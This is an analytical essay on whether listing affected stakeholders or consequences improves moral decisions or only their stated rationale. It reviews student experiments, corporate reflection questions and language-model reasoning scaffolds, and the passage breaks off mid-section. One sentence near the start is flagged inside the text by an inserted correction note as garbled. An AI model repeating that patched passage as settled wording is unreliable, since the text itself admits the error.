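# Does listing the people a decision affects improve moral judgment, or only how it is presented?

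## What listing affected parties is meant to do, and how one could tell

A listing step is an instruction to name the people and groups that a decision would make better or worse off, or the consequences for them, before judging what to do. Managers and ethics teachers often call these affected parties stakeholders. Suppose a town council must decide whether to cut a bus route that loses money. A councillor in a hurry might weigh the saving against the complaints of commuters who came to the meeting, and forget the night-shift workers who ride the bus at four in the morning and don't come to meetings. Writing down everyone the route serves may bring those workers to mind, and the hope is that the councillor then gives their interests some weight when voting.

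Listing affected parties is common in ethics teaching. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, in *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2021), has readers ask which individuals and groups have an important stake in the outcome, and then whether some concerns matter more. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a teaching tool in which students propose stakeholders for a product and a language model classifies each as direct, indirect or excluded. Companies also use the step. Hexcel's *Ethical Decision-Making Model* has employees begin by asking what the dilemma is and whom it affects, and suggests customers, suppliers, shareholders, employees and community members. Renerte, Baader and colleagues (2025), in *Organizational Ethics in Action*, found that at least 35% of the Fortune Global 200 and 59% of the S&P 200 give staff reflection questions of some kind. Those companies favour questions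 about law and company rules, so the share that has employees ask who gets hurt is presumably smaller.

The newest users are people who write prompts, the instructions given to a language model (a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives). Models often do better on hard questions if they first write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought or trace. A reasoning scaffold is a prompt that prescribes which steps the trace must contain. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) built a scaffold with five sections, in which the model describes a protagonist, lists the stakeholders and what each has at stake, projects the consequences of every option at least two steps ahead, states what remains uncertain, and only then commits to a decision.

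### Three things that could change

A listing step could change the council's verdict, meaning the option it chooses. A stronger claim is that it would improve the verdict. Or it could change only the rationale, meaning the reasons recorded with the verdict. For example, the council might cut the route as it would have done anyway, but mention the night shift in the minutes. Readers usually see the verdict and rationale together, so they can easily mistake a fuller rationale for a better decision.

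Cooper and Velásquez distinguish better judgment from better presentation when they set out their problem. Their opening example is a city council considering whether to close two downtown blocks to cars. A model told only to think step by step tends to pick a side within a few sentences and rarely names the merchants, residents, delivery drivers or emergency crews involved. They criticize the model's reasoning trace, but write that the model is "not necessarily wrong". Their main measures therefore count the parties and expressions of doubt in a trace. A model told to list stakeholders will very likely name more of them, but that doesn't show whether its advice about the two blocks improved.

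The same worry applies to judged quality, the score an answer gets from human raters or a model judge (a language model that scores other models' answers). *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, includes instructions for writing sample answers at different levels. The weak answer, written at the level of an average middle schooler, should miss the perspectives of many affected parties. The middling answer, at the level of a college student, should consider some of them but not be comprehensive. An answer can score higher on such a scale by naming more parties, whatever it recommends. Raters may also show verbosity bias, a tendency to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing.

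There is still a case for caring about a model's rationale. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. The University of Alabama at Birmingham summarises a paper in *Nature* whose writers, including Google DeepMind researchers, call competence probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. That seems right only if the model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its verdict.

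[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That argument holds only if the stated reasons are the ones that drove the verdict."]

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found none that checked this.

Naming parties is also a small part of judging. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what information is missing. A list of parties covers some of the first item. In the paper's first experiment, 590 people compared answers to twelve short moral cases, some written by language models and some by members of the public. GPT-4o did best at identifying features, with a score that implies it won about 58%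 of its comparisons with the human answers, but it had no significant advantage at drawing clear conclusions. Llama 3.3 had a significant advantage at drawing clear conclusions but not at identifying features. The margins are small, and a clear conclusion can be wrong, but noticing and concluding do seem to be separate skills.

### Better by which standard?

The least controversial standard is factual accuracy. Some philosophers equate correct moral judgments with those of an ideal observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes this observer as knowing all the relevant nonmoral facts, having no bias and making no faulty inferences. A council that learns who rides at four in the morning comes closer to the ideal observer's knowledge of the facts, but it still has to decide what it owes those riders.

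Impartiality is harder to agree on. Bernard Gert defines a person as impartial toward a group, in some respect, if and only if the person's actions in that respect aren't influenced by which members gain or lose. Many philosophers think morality sometimes requires partiality, as when parents take special care of their own children. Impartiality can also miss considerations that aren't parties. In the encyclopedia's example, a parent who has promised an heirloom to one of two sons flips a coin to decide which of them gets it. A list of affected parties would show two sons with similar stakes but leave out the promise.

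Researchers can test whether moral judgments are consistent without agreeing on the right answer, by rewording a case and checking whether the verdict changes. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 28 tested consistency. But a council that ignores night workers every time would pass such a test, because its judgments would be consistent.

Far more of the papers (52) compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, often labels from paid raters or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, and that pooling their judgments can produce an inconsistent set. Kilov and colleagues add that a system which perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematics questions would reproduce their mistakes. The objection is strong when testing whether listing affected parties helps, because a decider who remembers the night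 shift will score worse if the raters forgot it.

The remaining standard is the chooser's own settled view. Kwan, McLean and Raicu, in *Introduction to "A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making"* (2021), say that the Markkula framework aims to help users make decisions that fit their own values and that they are less likely to regret, not to tell them what is right. In John Rawls's more demanding version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people start from judgments made while informed, calm and without a personal stake, then adjust their judgments and general principles until the two agree. A study could approximate this by asking the councillors again a month later. However, someone can meet all of Rawls's starting conditions and still be confidently and badly mistaken.

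These standards can conflict over one decision. A mother who plans to spend her savings on her daughter's tuition might list everyone the money could help, then give it to a food bank instead. If the money does more good there, someone who counts everybody's interests equally will call that an improvement. Someone who thinks parents have special duties may call it a mistake, raters may disagree, and the mother may regret it within the year. Researchers who report "more ethical" decisions have chosen among these standards, and their finding means little unless readers know which they chose.

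### A weighted sum, as an illustration

A little arithmetic shows when a longer list can matter. Choose option A over option B when

Σ wᵢ × dᵢ > 0

where dᵢ is how much better A is than B for party i, and wᵢ is the weight that party gets. This is an illustration, and a poor fit for anyone who thinks rights or promises can override a total. Let A be cutting the bus route and B keeping it, with every weight set to 1.

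| Parties on the list | Sum | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council +6, commuters −4 | +2 | Cut |
| The same, plus a shopkeeper −1 | +1 | Cut |
| Council +6, commuters −4, night-shift workers −5 | −3 | Keep |
| All four | −4 | Keep |

Adding the night-shift workers to the list reverses the verdict, but adding the shopkeeper doesn't change it, whether or not the night-shift workers are listed. So listing affects the verdict only if it brings in a party the decider had overlooked and that party's stake is large enough to change which option comes out ahead. We should expect no change in an easy case, or when the decider already had the night-shift workers in mind.

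Listing a party doesn't determine its weight. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) discusses the owner of a for-profit prison, who may have a stake in a new technology. One proposed definition says a legitimate stakeholder is someone to whom the designer has a moral or contractual obligation beyond the basic duties owed to all people. The owner doesn't meet this definition, so the designer has no duty to value the owner's perspective. The owner therefore has a dᵢ in the sum, but a weight near zero.

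Prompts differ on this point as well. One in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) asks the model to identify stakeholders, describe how each sees the case, and determine whose perspective is most justified. Read literally, that gives one party all the weight, so if the council's view is the most justified, the bus route is cut whatever the night shift stands to lose. A prompt in *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024) ends with a question about the collective good of all the stakeholders, which is closer to the full sum. It also has the model do perspective taking, which means imagining the situation from each stakeholder's point of view without consulting them.

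The sum goes wrong if each line counts as one, however many people it represents. In a modified version of the example, 400 riders would each lose 1 from the cut, while one shopkeeper would gain 3 because parking replaces the bus stop. Counting by line gives −1 + 3 = +2, so the council cuts the route, but counting by person gives −400 + 3 = −397. The underlying habit is what psychologists call scope neglect, which means giving a harm nearly the same weight however many people it affects. The opposite error is also possible, since splitting the riders into students, nurses and pensioners would triple their lines without changing the number of riders.

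A longer list may also cause decision paralysis, in which the decider postpones, splits or refuses the decision because there are more considerations to weigh. Delay is sometimes justified, though. If nobody knows how many people ride at four in the morning, the council should probably find out before deciding.

### What a good study needs

If councils that list affected parties judge differently from councils that don't, the difference might arise because the listers were more conscientious to begin with, or because they make lists only for hard cases. Assigning the listing step at random deals with this problem because the groups should then be otherwise alike on average.

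Listing also takes time, and people may decide differently only because they thought for longer. A study therefore needs a matched control, a group that spends as much time or writes as much without listing anyone. The problem is serious for language models. Cooper and Velásquez's scaffold produced outputs five to seven times longer than ordinary chain of thought, so they also compared it with a prompt asking for long, detailed reasoning.

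The researcher then has to score the verdict separately from its rationale. Ideally the scorer sees only "cut" or "keep" and applies a standard fixed in advance, because a scorer who reads the whole answer may give credit for the list itself.

Finally, the decision should carry real stakes where possible. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found that real moral decisions can dramatically contradict the choices people make in hypothetical ones. Adding context to the hypothetical scenarios brought answers closer to real behaviour, which partly helps when real stakes would be unethical or too expensive. Baader, Egorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Effects of Ethical Decision Aids*, attached incentives to the choices in their experiments on reflection questions. In the first experiment, with 1,986 participants, showing the questions alone had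 no effect on decisions. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to real stakes is a task in which it acts on a decision instead of describing what it would do. Only two of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey used interactive scenarios.

Even a study with all four features can miss an effect if the case description already identifies the affected people. Nearly all the papers in that survey used cases that highlighted the morally relevant features. When Kilov and colleagues mixed those features in with irrelevant details in a second experiment, several models that had matched or beaten the public did significantly worse than people at finding them. A fair test of the listing step would include the night-shift workers only as a detail in the timetable, so that the decider has to find them.

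## Students asked to list consequences before judging

Some of the closest evidence on listing comes from university students who wrote down an action's consequences before judging it. A list of consequences isn't quite the same as a list of the people affected, but it can include them, as when a student writes that customers will get faulty radios.

In *Consequences Identification in Forecasting and Ethical Decision-making* (Stenmark, Antes and colleagues, 2011), 104 psychology undergraduates played a manager at an invented electronics company. Each student read about the company, then read eight emails from its employees, each with a different problem. In reply to each email, the student described possible actions, predicted their possible consequences, and gave a final decision with a rationale. The researchers also varied the background story, so that some students read that the company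 was losing clients or that two of its units were feuding. Neither change had a detectable effect on the scores.

Four doctoral students scored the answers after 20 hours of training. They counted the consequences in each answer and rated how well the student had identified the critical ones, those that mattered most to the problem. They rated the quality of the forecast by its detail, complexity and attention to the critical aspects of the case. They also gave the decision and its rationale an "ethicality" score from 1 to 5.

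### Longer lists and better lists

Stenmark and colleagues analysed the scores with regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding the others constant. If every measure is in standard deviations (a unit for the typical spread of scores), their result for ethicality was

ethicality = 0.08 × number of consequences + 0.48 × critical consequences − 0.21 × long-term focus + other terms

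where the other terms cover gender, motivation, pressure and conflict. A student who was one standard deviation better at naming critical consequences scored about half a standard deviation higher on ethicality. The figure for the number of consequences was too small to distinguish from zero, and so was the figure for long-term focus. For forecast quality, the number of consequences had a coefficient of 0.28 and critical consequences had 0.60, both statistically significant. So longer lists went with better marks for the forecast, but not for the decision.

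Writing a longer list may still help, because a student who writes ten consequences instead of five may hit on a critical one. The regression counts that benefit under naming critical consequences, since the 0.08 for list length comes from comparing students who did equally well at naming them. The pattern fits the bus route example, where adding the night-shift workers reversed the verdict but adding the shopkeeper didn't change it.

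Stenmark and colleagues describe the result less carefully in the abstract, where they write that identifying potential consequences was "positively associated with both higher quality forecasts and more ethical decisions". A reader would probably conclude that students who listed more consequences made more ethical decisions, but that hypothesis failed. In their discussion, they even suggest that the link between a larger number of consequences and better decisions would also hold outside the laboratory. The abstract of a dissertation with the same title, *Consequences Identification in Forecasting and Ethical Decision-making*, is more exact and links the larger number only to forecast quality.

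Even the forecast result is weaker than it looks. The consequence measures accounted for about 70% of the variation in forecast quality, compared with about 16% for ethicality. The 70% is suspiciously high because the judges rated both the consequences and the forecast quality from the students' written forecasts. They gave marks for detail when a forecast covered people, groups and tasks, so a student who listed more consequences would score higher almost automatically.

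Stenmark and colleagues also argue that naming critical consequences leads to a better forecast, which leads to a more ethical decision. When they added forecast quality to the regression, the coefficient for critical consequences fell from 0.48 to 0.17, as their account predicts. But the coefficient would also fall if the judges had a good overall impression of some students and marked them up on everything.

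### What the ethicality score rewards

Two flaws limit this study's evidence on the effect of listing consequences. First, Stenmark and colleagues didn't manipulate how many consequences students listed. Students who listed more may have been more diligent or more interested in ethics to begin with. The researchers adjusted for gender and self-reported motivation, which helps but can't rule out every difference of this kind. Second, every student was asked to list consequences, so there is no comparison group for measuring the effect of the instruction itself.

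The other flaw is in how the study measured the outcome. The judges looked for three markers of ethicality: regard for the welfare of others, attention to personal responsibilities, and respect for social obligations. They defined the first partly as "attention and care for the welfare of others". They read the rationale as well as the decision.

Suppose two students both decide to ship a radio with a minor fault. One cites only the deadline, while the other also mentions worrying about elderly customers who rely on the radio for storm warnings. Their verdicts are the same, but the second student can earn a higher ethicality score. A listing step prompts students to write about concerns that raise scores on this scale, and verbosity bias might raise them further. The published figures don't show how much of the 0.48 came from better verdicts and how much from fuller rationales.

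The judges could have avoided this problem by scoring each decision with its rationale hidden.

### Consequences for oneself and for others

An earlier study, *Strategies in Forecasting Outcomes in Ethical Decision-Making* (Stenmark, Antes and colleagues, 2010), found that students who identified the critical causes of a problem made decisions that judges rated as more ethical. As in the later study, the number of items listed, in this case causes, made no difference.

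Stenmark (2013), in *Forecasting and ethical decision-making*, then ran a version of the consequences study with 76 students and four emails. To create real pressure, Stenmark told some students that better answers would earn them more chances in a $50 prize draw. These students felt more pressure, but their scores didn't differ detectably from the others'. Unlike in the earlier study, the judges rated consequences for the student and consequences for other people separately.

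Naming consequences for others predicted higher ethicality, with a coefficient of 0.53, while naming consequences for oneself had a coefficient of zero. The number of consequences had a coefficient of −0.39, so among students with the same ratings on the other measures, such as naming critical consequences and consequences for others, those with longer lists scored lower on ethicality. Students with longer lists may not have scored lower overall.

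The same scoring problem applies to the split between self and others, which seems to support listing affected parties. If part of the ethicality score is regard for others, then students who write about others should score higher on it. Stenmark acknowledges that using the same judges for all the measures may have inflated the links between them.

The printed numbers are also inconsistent. The regression table gives critical consequences a coefficient of −0.53, while the text and abstract describe the relationship as positive. A negative coefficient would mean that naming critical consequences went with less ethical decisions, the reverse of the 2011 result. The minus sign is probably a misprint, but forecast quality also has a positive coefficient in one table and negative coefficients in two others, and the figures for variance explained don't add up. The paper reports the direction of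 the result for list length consistently, but there is little reason to trust its exact size.

Stenmark still recommends that ethics courses teach people to consider many consequences, arguing that this improves forecasting. But in this study, the number of consequences didn't significantly predict forecast quality either.

### Assigning the list at random

In the doctoral dissertation *Predicting Potential Pitfalls*, Watts (2017) randomly chose which participants would list consequences. The earlier studies had not done this. Participants read short cases in which someone had chosen to act unethically. In one case, a young accountant named Tom does not report a senior colleague's improper expense claim after the colleague hints that Tom could lose his job. In another, Anna keeps quiet about a fellow student whose work with an arsenic compound may be releasing poisonous particles into the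 air of their laboratory.

In Experiment 1, 137 students in four groups each read three cases. One group rated each case straight after reading it. The other three groups first listed four possible consequences of the act, eight possible consequences, or eight details they remembered from the story. The group that listed details was a control for time, since remembering details was meant to take about as long as listing consequences. All the students used a seven-point scale to rate how much harm the act would do, whether the person should have refrained from it, and whether they would do the same themselves. Higher numbers here mean more harm, a harsher judgment and less willingness to do the same.

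| Experiment 1 | No task | Eight details | Four consequences | Eight consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted harm | 4.21 | 4.53 | 4.68 | 4.78 |
| Act judged wrong | 4.33 | 4.56 | 5.09 | 4.64 |
| Unwilling to do the same | 4.43 | 4.56 | 5.29 | 5.05 |

Compared with students who had no task, those who listed eight consequences predicted more harm, and those who listed four judged the act more harshly. Both groups were also less willing to copy the act. All four differences were significant, but only one remained so when the comparison was with students who recalled details. Students who listed four consequences were less willing to copy the act than those who recalled details (5.29 against 4.56).

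Without the matched control, listing consequences would have looked considerably more effective. Watts suspects that recalling details made students pay closer attention to the story, and therefore doubts that the recall task worked as a control. But a matched control is meant to account for this kind of effect. If recalling the story has much of the same effect as listing consequences, then less of the benefit comes from the list itself.

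The groups were small, though, with 31 to 39 students in each, so a real difference could fail to reach significance. When asked whether the act was wrong, students who had listed four consequences scored 0.53 points higher than those who had recalled details. A rough 95% interval for that gap, calculated from the published means and spreads, runs from −0.1 to 1.2 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to quite large.

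### Two more experiments

Watts used the same four tasks in two further experiments. Experiment 2, with 127 students, also tested whether the effects would last. In Experiment 3, with 257 students, Watts added a memory test to see whether mental load would interfere with judgment.

Watts says higher scores on the willingness question mean less willingness, but the means for these two experiments match the written results only if lower scores mean less willingness. Subtracting those means from 8 makes them comparable to the means in Experiment 1.

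| Experiments 2 and 3 | No task | Eight details | Four consequences | Eight consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exp. 2, act judged wrong | 4.18 | 3.73 | 4.69 | 5.00 |
| Exp. 2, unwilling to do the same | 4.32 | 4.17 | 4.70 | 5.31 |
| Exp. 3, predicted harm | 4.81 | 4.61 | 5.05 | 5.04 |
| Exp. 3, act judged wrong | 5.04 | 4.59 | 5.10 | 5.28 |
| Exp. 3, unwilling to do the same | 4.80 | 4.94 | 5.50 | 5.22 |

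Here the matched control no longer explains the results away. In Experiment 2, students who listed eight consequences judged the act more harshly than those who recalled details, and were less willing to copy it. In Experiment 3, both listing groups predicted more harm than the details group. (Predicted harm didn't differ significantly between groups in Experiment 2.)

In both experiments, students who recalled details judged the act 0.45 points less harshly than students given no task. Searching their memory for trivia may have distracted them from what was wrong with the act, or the difference may be chance. Listing therefore appears to have a larger effect when compared with recalling details than with no task. In Experiment 3, students who listed four consequences scored 5.10 on whether the act was wrong, compared with 5.04 for students given no task.

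A reasonable test is whether a listing group significantly beat both controls. Neither listing group did so on predicted harm in any experiment. Only the eight-consequence group in Experiment 2 did so on whether the act was wrong. One listing group did so on willingness to do the same in each of the three experiments, the four-consequence group in Experiments 1 and 3 and the eight-consequence group in Experiment 2. The average willingness of the two listing groups differed from that of each control by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

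Listing consequences probably changes more than the rationale. These students wrote no rationale, yet after listing consequences they were less inclined to say they would do what Tom or Anna did. This is better evidence than anything in the Stenmark studies.

It is unclear whether four consequences work better than eight, because the two groups never differed significantly. *Looking around and looking ahead* (2022) also varied the length of the list, asking participants to forecast many or few outcomes before settling on a plan. The results suggest that strong social agreement about a case may not improve decisions unless people forecast extensively and the consequences are large, so the best length may depend on the case.

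### Better judgment or harsher judgment?

In all of Watts's cases, the person had done something unethical, so a harsher rating always counted as a better one. But listing consequences might just make people find fault. If asked for eight consequences of a colleague's long lunch, most of us could come up with some harms, and might then think worse of the colleague. In Watts's experiments, that harshness would count as an improvement. A few cases where the person had acted well would have shown whether listing made the students more accurate or only more severe.

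The order of the tasks may matter too. A student who has just typed out eight consequences of Anna's silence will find it awkward to then agree that the silence will do little harm, so some of the effect could come from a wish to appear consistent.

Watts excluded students who didn't follow the instructions or finish the survey, and notes that fewer of those assigned to list eight consequences met this standard. Those who remained in that group may have been more conscientious than the students in the other groups, which would partly undo the benefit of random assignment.

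The students were also rating other people's conduct. They risked nothing by saying "I would not do that" about an accountant in a story, whereas Tom stood to lose his job. Most of the participants were women of about 19 taking psychology courses at one small private university, and probably few had faced a choice like Tom's.

### Does the effect last?

In Experiment 2, students did their assigned task on two cases, rated a third without it, and came back a week later to rate a fourth. The groups didn't differ on any measure in the third or fourth case, so the effect had disappeared within the first session. Watts concludes that people would need to list consequences each time they assess a dilemma. That makes the method better suited to a company that can print reflection questions on a form than to an ethics course, where teachers hope students will keep using it unprompted.

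Two practice cases is very little training, and nobody told the students that the procedure was useful or that they should keep using it. The analysis also left out the 23 students who did not return for the second session, so those who remained may have been more inclined than most to think ahead.

Experiment 3 tested the effect of mental load. Half of the students held a string of letters in memory while answering each question, and the rest reported the letters before they saw the question. Load made no detectable difference to any rating, and it didn't alter the effect of listing. But the letters appeared only after the students had finished their lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tired or distracted person would make a worse list, which is probably the more practical question.

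### Ethics courses and a discussion with AI

Longer training seems to do better. Watts cites a meta-analysis that pooled results from 106 research ethics courses with 10,069 trainees. It reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. Courses that taught forecasting had a d of 0.71, and courses that taught the analysis of consequences had a d of 0.68. Of the twelve kinds of content, only the analysis of emotions had a larger effect, at 0.76. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.71 puts the average trainee above about 76% of the comparison group, which is a large effect for a course.

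It's hard to say how much of these gains comes from listing consequences, because a course that covers forecasting usually covers other things too, and its teachers may be better. The outcome measures also vary. Watts describes the gains as increases in the ethicality of decisions, but evaluators of ethics courses also use measures such as knowledge of the rules, awareness of ethical issues and answers to written cases. Where they grade written cases on a scale like Stenmark's, a trainee can again gain marks by writing a fuller rationale. None of these measures records how trainees behave back at work.

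Other reviewers are less enthusiastic about ethics training. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* pooled 25 programmes and found minimal effects on ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* describes the effects of most ethics training as modest at best, though perhaps improving, and adds that many published studies omit details needed for meta-analysis.

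*Ethics Training Agents* reports a much larger effect. In the study, 45 science and engineering undergraduates discussed a contact lens with a built-in camera. They worked in groups of three, each with an AI facilitator and three AI participants that had different ethical outlooks. The students first spent 10 to 15 minutes identifying stakeholders, then wrote reviews of the lens from assigned points of view, picked out problems and proposed solutions. Their awareness of ethical issues increased (d = 1.43), as did their reasoning about consequences (d = 1.28).

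Those figures come from questionnaires in which the students rated themselves before and after the session. One item asked whether they were aware that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups. Students who had just spent an hour naming such groups would very likely agree more strongly. The researchers had no control group, and they acknowledge that novelty or general learning could explain part of the change. Students said the stakeholder and review stages most challenged their usual thinking, and one said that engineers tend to go straight to the problem and solution. But the gains are in how ethically aware the students felt, and the researchers didn't compare their decisions about the lens with those of students who had skipped the stakeholder stage.

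## Reflection questions in company codes of conduct

Watts's results support asking people to think about each case as it comes up. Many large companies already print short questions for this purpose, which researchers call contemplation questions, in their codes of conduct. One typical example is "Would the public approve of my decision?" Another is whether the company's reputation would suffer if the decision came out.

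Renerte and colleagues collected 727 of these questions from the world's largest companies and used a survey of employees to sort them into five categories. The table pairs each category with a question from *Verantwortungsvoll entscheiden im Zeitalter von Digitalisierung und Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Hauser, Tanner and colleagues, 2026), a German-language handbook on decisions about data projects. The pairing is approximate, especially in the first row.

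| Category | A question of roughly this kind |
| --- | --- |
| Law and Reputation | Would the public approve of this project if it read about it in the newspaper? |
| Company Policies and Culture | Does the project fit our company's values? |
| Universal Principles | Am I treating others as I would like them to treat me? |
| Self | Would I have a clear conscience? |
| Peers | Would I be proud if my family and friends found out? |

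Employees rated questions about universal principles and personal values as more useful than the legal and organisational questions that companies favour. But a question that employees find useful may not change their decisions, so we can't tell from these ratings alone which kind a company should include.

Contemplation questions are similar to a listing step, but not the same. In one of the handbook's cases, management asks an employee to merge records of customers' age, gender and place of residence with records of their purchases. The merged data would reveal individual customers' buying habits and allow better-targeted advertising. Customers agreed to the use of their data when they registered, and the legal department has approved the project, but the employee must decide whether to go ahead.

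The people most affected are the customers. The questions about family, friends and newspaper readers bring to mind people who would judge the decision, most of whom have no stake in it. The question about company values directs attention to the employer. Only the question about treating others as oneself leads fairly directly to the customers, and even then the employee has to work out who the "others" are. Someone could answer all five honestly without thinking about a customer. Imagining a newspaper story might bring to mind the people who would complain in it, but in a listing step the employee is asked to name them.

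### Two experiments with money at stake

Baader and colleagues ran two experiments on whether contemplation questions change what people do. Participants read vignettes, short stories that end in a choice, and their choices had monetary consequences. In a hypothetical case, a participant might play a sales agent who earns a real bonus by keeping quiet about a defect. This is a harder test than Watts's, in which the students had nothing to lose. The researchers also preregistered both experiments, recording their plans in advance, so they had less freedom to look for a favourable result.

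In Study 1, merely showing people the questions had no effect on their decisions, either overall or for any of the viewpoints the questions invoked.

An earlier conference abstract by one of the paper's co-authors, Witt's *Promoting Integrity through Simple but Smart Questions*, is slightly more favourable about what appears to be the same experiment. Witt writes that participants saw either no question or one of 15, and that a few questions had a positive impact, with "overall marginal effects". The two accounts are compatible, because a few questions could appear to work by chance. If all 15 had no effect and a researcher tested each one separately at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one apparent effect would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, assuming independent tests. A few successes out of 15 are therefore weak evidence until the same questions succeed again.

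The null result does not rule out a modest effect of any single question, because the study's 1,986 participants, if spread evenly over 16 groups, come to only about 124 per group. But Witt also found no difference between categories of question, so the employees' preference for universal principles was not matched by any visible difference in behaviour.

People skim printed questions, and an obvious remedy is to make them answer. Study 2 did this with 1,322 participants. According to Witt, the plan was for people to decide once without help, then return two weeks later and answer contemplation questions before making a final decision. There was again no overall effect. (The extra time that answering takes, which complicated Watts's first experiment, can't have inflated an average effect that the researchers didn't find.)

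For anyone deciding whether to put reflection questions in a code of conduct, the most important finding is probably that answering them was not associated with better decisions on average. The answers create a record that an employee reflected, which a compliance officer may find reassuring even if the decision is no better. Researchers also look for this gap between reasons and verdicts in language models.

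Baader and colleagues left this null result out of the abstract of their first version, in February 2025, and reported a difference between two kinds of participant instead. In the revised abstract, they report the null result first.

### Who did better and who did worse

The difference concerns moral identity, which is how central moral traits such as honesty and kindness are to a person's sense of self. The standard measure comes from Aquino and Reed (2002), in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, a study of how misconduct grows, describes the part of the measure that researchers often use. Respondents read nine traits (caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind) and picture someone who has them. They then rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree)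 to 7 (strongly agree). One statement is that being such a person is an important part of who they are. Two statements are worded in the opposite direction, such as that having these traits isn't really important to them, so researchers reverse those scores by subtracting them from 8.

Someone who gives 7, 6 and 6 to the three positive statements and 2 to each of the two reversed ones, which then count as 6, scores (7 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 5 = 6.2, which is high. Few people will firmly deny wanting to be kind and honest, so a low scorer is more likely to care only mildly about these traits than to reject them. The scores are also self-reported, and some people presumably exaggerate.

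Baader and colleagues report in their abstract that answering the questions in Study 2 "marginally" increased ethical decisions among people with high moral identity and significantly reduced them among people with low moral identity. "Marginally" probably means that the increase fell just short of statistical significance. If so, the harmful effect is better supported than the helpful one.

The split between subgroups may be due to chance. Researchers who find no overall effect can usually find some subgroup that shows one, because participants differ in age, gender, seniority and much else. In the revised abstract, the researchers say they "uncover a striking heterogeneity", which sounds more like a discovery than a confirmed prediction. Preregistration makes the split more credible only if the plan named this comparison.

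Still, this is a more convincing subgroup result than most, because the two effects point in opposite directions. Suppose the increase was barely marginal (1.65 standard errors above zero) and the decrease barely significant (1.96 below). If the two estimates are independent and equally precise, the gap between them is (1.65 + 1.96) / √2, or about 2.55 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time. If the researchers could have split the sample by any of ten unrelated traits, the chance of at least one such gap rises to about 10%. The split is probably real, but researchers should repeat the experiment with moral identity as the main prediction before a company uses it to screen staff or redesign its code.

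### Room for an excuse

Baader and colleagues explain the split by motivated moral reasoning, in which a person starts from the conclusion they would like to reach about right and wrong. Without a prompt, the invented sales agent may feel uneasy about hiding the defect and disclose it without thinking much further. When asked whether the public would approve, an agent who wants the bonus can give the convenient answer that every seller does this and the defect is small. After writing that down, the agent feels freer to take the money.

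An agent with high moral identity could build the same excuse but has more to lose by accepting it, because hiding the defect would damage a self-image they value. The question is therefore more likely to work as intended for that agent. According to the project description in *Promoting Honesty in Business*, from the German research funder DFG, contemplation questions were expected to raise concerns about private and public self-image. If they work that way, they should have less effect on people who care less about seeing themselves as moral.

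The account fits the split and has some outside support. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* reports that rationalisation drives the growth of misconduct more in people with low moral identity than in those with high. But the account may not be the reason for the split, and at least three others are worth considering.

A person's own answer to a reflection question may become an anchor, without any excuse-making. In the first main experiment of *Mis-Nudging Morality*, 82 university participants counted bell rings in an unpleasant noise. They earned 25 cents for a 67-second task, then did a 285-second one and privately took their own pay from a bowl holding $10 in quarters. Those who first wrote down how much they believed they should be paid took $2.35 on average, compared with $1.03 for those who went straight to the bowl.

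Of 40 MBA students given a description of the experiment, 37 predicted that writing the figure down would restrain people more than going straight to the bowl, but it restrained them less. The paper's explanation is hypothetical bias, a gap between what people say about an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. Participants wrote down $3.65 on average, perhaps because they didn't foresee how awkward it would feel to scoop out that many quarters. At the bowl they took the amount they had written or less, but still more than the people who went straight there. Asking for the figure in a more realistic way weakened the effect.

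An anchor of this kind could be affecting decisions in Study 2 if people with low moral identity give laxer answers and then stick to them. But hypothetical bias alone would predict worse decisions for everyone, and Baader and colleagues found no average change.

Some participants in Study 2 may also have sincerely disagreed with the researchers about what was ethical. In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, Kurschilgen (2023) observes that some people think fairness means equality, while others put more weight on efficiency. Kurschilgen's model predicts that reflecting on what is right will make people's choices less selfish but also more polarised, because each person follows their own ideal more closely. Some participants may therefore have thought harder and concluded that the option the researchers counted as unethical was acceptable, in which case their decisions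 improved by their own standard even though they got worse by the researchers'.

The third explanation is reassurance. People who check a decision against five standards and find no conflict may feel more confident in it, whether or not they want a bonus. People with low moral identity may simply notice fewer conflicts.

Testing people without a bonus for the unethical option could help distinguish these explanations. The harmful effect should disappear if people make excuses to collect the bonus, but remain if it comes from sincere disagreement or reassurance.

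### Questions that name the harm

Hauser and colleagues come close to running that test, because the professionals in their two online studies judged hypothetical projects. Each project was legal but ethically risky, as in the case of the merged customer records. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable the project was, how likely they would be to carry it out, and whether it felt right, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. About ten days later, participants rated the projects again, this time after working through contemplation questions.

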